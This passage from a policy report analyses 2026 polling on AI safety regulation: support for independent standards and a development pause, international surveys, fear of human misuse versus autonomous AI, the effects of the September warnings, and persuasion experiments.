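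Support for safety standards was higher and varied less between pollsters. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. In June, Verasight (2026), a survey company, found that 89% would make companies publish the results of all internal safety tests, and 81% would let the federal government block the release of any system it considered risky. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for regulation and wrote the questions, but Quinnipiac found a similar result, which makes bias less of a worry.

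People disagree much more about who should be in charge. In Verasight's poll, 81% of respondents would let the government block a release, but only 49% said the government, rather than the companies, should have the final say on safety standards. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found voters divided between oversight by the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI. A legislator can therefore be fairly confident that the public wants safety standards, but not that it wants a particular agency to write them.

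### Opinion outside the United States

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain, and support for continuing ranged from 30.6% to 39.8% across the five countries.

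Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, gives figures for six countries where more people supported pausing AI development than continuing it, though many were undecided. Support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51%, with the highest in Britain. These figures don't support the report's claim that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe want a pause.

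Between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought this almost certain. The share was higher in the United States, at 17%, but Americans were no more likely than Britons to want a pause.

People in several of the countries also told Public First that they would accept falling behind other nations if it meant developing AI more safely. American opinion was more divided by party. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% favoured a pause and 40% favoured continuing, and almost half thought the United States should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks. These answers bear on whether governments could agree to slow down together, but the survey covered only Western democracies, so it provides no evidence about opinion in China, whose cooperation matters most for a long pause.

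### Fear of people and fear of machines

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of adults worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 33% worried more about the agents. CBS News likewise found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that even more worried about people using the models to do it.

The finding that 73% were concerned about human survival doesn't clearly support the warnings from Anthropic's staff, which are mostly about loss of control. Many respondents may have been thinking of a dictator or a terrorist with a powerful tool. Someone with that fear has more reason to support safeguards on customers' use than limits on what developers do internally.

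The public's ranking of the two dangers is reasonable for the near future, and Stuart Russell shares it. But it is a poor guide to which is more likely to cause extinction, because Quinnipiac asked about harm in general. Respondents also had to choose which danger worried them more, so many of the 52% may fear autonomous agents nearly as much.

### What would supporters give up?

The drawbacks of regulation that pollsters mention mostly affect companies or the country as a whole. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development. Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between safe and responsible development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety and 23% staying ahead. In an August 2026 survey reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% favoured minimal regulation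 to promote innovation.

None of these polls reported answers about paying more for AI, losing access to a model or waiting longer for a medicine, so they don't show whether people would accept such burdens themselves. A pollster could ask Americans whether they would each pay $2,900, their share of rules costing a trillion dollars, to make extinction less likely. Support would probably be lower than for a rule with no stated price. Verasight found that 69% of adults would make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, which suggests that people readily support expensive measures when somebody else pays.

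Two polls together suggest that most regular AI users support independent safety standards. Fox News found in December 2025 that 48% of registered voters used AI at least once a month. In Quinnipiac's poll, 14% of adults either opposed the standards or had no opinion. Even if all of them were monthly users, about 70% of monthly users would have supported the standards, assuming the two polls describe roughly the same public. That minimum would be higher if more people use AI now than in December.

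A law requiring independent standards would therefore not override the objections of most users, because most users want one. The same calculation cannot establish whether most users want a pause, because the 52% of adults in Politico's poll who wanted development to continue or were undecided could include every monthly user.

The Rutgers survey also found that daily users were about as worried about AI as Americans overall (48% compared with half). But people who worry about AI in general may not accept limits on their own use of it. Most users are unlike the biologists and AI researchers who lost the most under the restrictions of 2026, and a national poll of 2,000 people would include hardly any of these specialists.

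### Before and after the warnings of September

Politico's interviews began five days after Coxon resigned and the day after Amodei published his essay. By 20 September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Legislators may therefore wonder whether the polls measured settled opinion or temporary alarm.

Many Americans favored caution on AI three years before break-ins by AI agents caused alarm. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that in early September, 63% told YouGov that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

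A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that about 80% of voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. On a similar question in the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, the figures were 73% and 23%. The wording and samples differed, so this doesn't show that caution became less popular, but there is no sign that it became much more popular either.

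The best evidence comes from pollsters who repeated a question exactly. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure in September was 53%. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of people thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but a three-point change could easily be chance in a sample of 1,277.

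Other measures had also risen well before September. The share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI grew from 69% to 74% between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Rutgers found that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Americans seem to have been turning against AI gradually for at least a year, and the September warnings seem to have changed their general view of it very little.

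But none of these repeated questions mentioned extinction. Fear of extinction may have jumped in September without affecting whether people thought AI was useful in daily life. To measure the effect of Coxon's warning, a pollster would have had to ask the same question about extinction shortly before and after it. Jain's 27% from June can't be compared directly with Politico's 37% for a significant risk or worse, because "likely" and "significant risk" mean different things.

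An October poll gives a little evidence that the fear lasted. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. In each state, 60% to 65% agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). That is close to Politico's national figure of 63%. However, people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them. A month is also too short to show whether support would survive a quiet year or a long delay to a popular product.

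The published margins of error don't cover any of these problems. A margin of three points means that another random sample, asked the same question at the same time, would probably give a result within about three points of the true figure. Changing the wording can shift the result by several times that much. The margin is also valid only if the sample is close to random. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random selection, while web panels such as the one behind AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) often consist largely of people who volunteered to take surveys.

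### The midterm exit poll

In an NBC exit poll from the November midterm elections, more than half of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). Lau and colleagues describe this as an apparent mandate for lawmakers to address AI, though they find it unclear what form that will take.

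The mandate is especially unclear because the exit poll combined AI with data centers, so some of the voters counted in NBC's figure may not have been thinking about frontier models. A voter who feared extinction could give the same answer as one who was angry about electricity bills or a construction worker who hoped a new data center would bring jobs. An AP poll in September found that about 60% of Americans supported limits on new data centers, and that concern about their effect on water supplies and electricity prices was widespread.

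In June, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since voters can treat many issues as major factors but name only two as most important. Jain found that a quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. The headline's conclusion that these people "don't care" goes too far. Some may think politicians can do nothing about AI, or may have more immediate worries, such as paying the rent. But politicians who supported expensive restrictions in June could not have counted on gaining many votes.

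### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can show whether a particular argument changes people's minds. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, some people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms. Participants overall were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

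This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. It is less informative about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also a much weaker experience than following the news of September 2026. The results also don't show that stories about extinction make people willing to accept restrictions, because people can be concerned about a danger without supporting a rule to address it.

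Opponents of restriction often argue that the United States must build powerful AI before China does. In a September 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute put this argument to voters in five ways, and a majority rejected it each time. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to the wording of any one version, although the institute, which favours regulation, wrote all five.

Support for a proposal seems to depend a little on whose name is attached to it. In Verasight's poll, support for transferring company stock to the public fell from 69% to 64% when the question linked the proposal to Bernie Sanders. But 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders–Casar plan in the Data for Progress poll, so his involvement need not prevent a rule from winning support across parties.

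Most people answer polls about AI without having studied the subject. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, tries to correct for this by briefing people before asking for their views. Its questionnaire on AI described the technology's benefits, then the fear that criminals or hostile groups could use it against power grids or military weapons systems, and some experts' concerns about highly intelligent programs. Answers given after a briefing are a better guide to what people would want if they knew more. But if everyone gets the same briefing, nobody can tell how much it changed their answers or which part changed them.

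The same difficulty applies to the comparison of AI with atomic weapons, which none of these polls tested. A researcher could test it by giving two randomly chosen groups the same case for regulating AI, telling only one group that nobody may own an atomic bomb, and asking both about the same law. The comparison might well be persuasive. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change. But the comparison might also backfire with people who use a chatbot every day and see no resemblance to a bomb.
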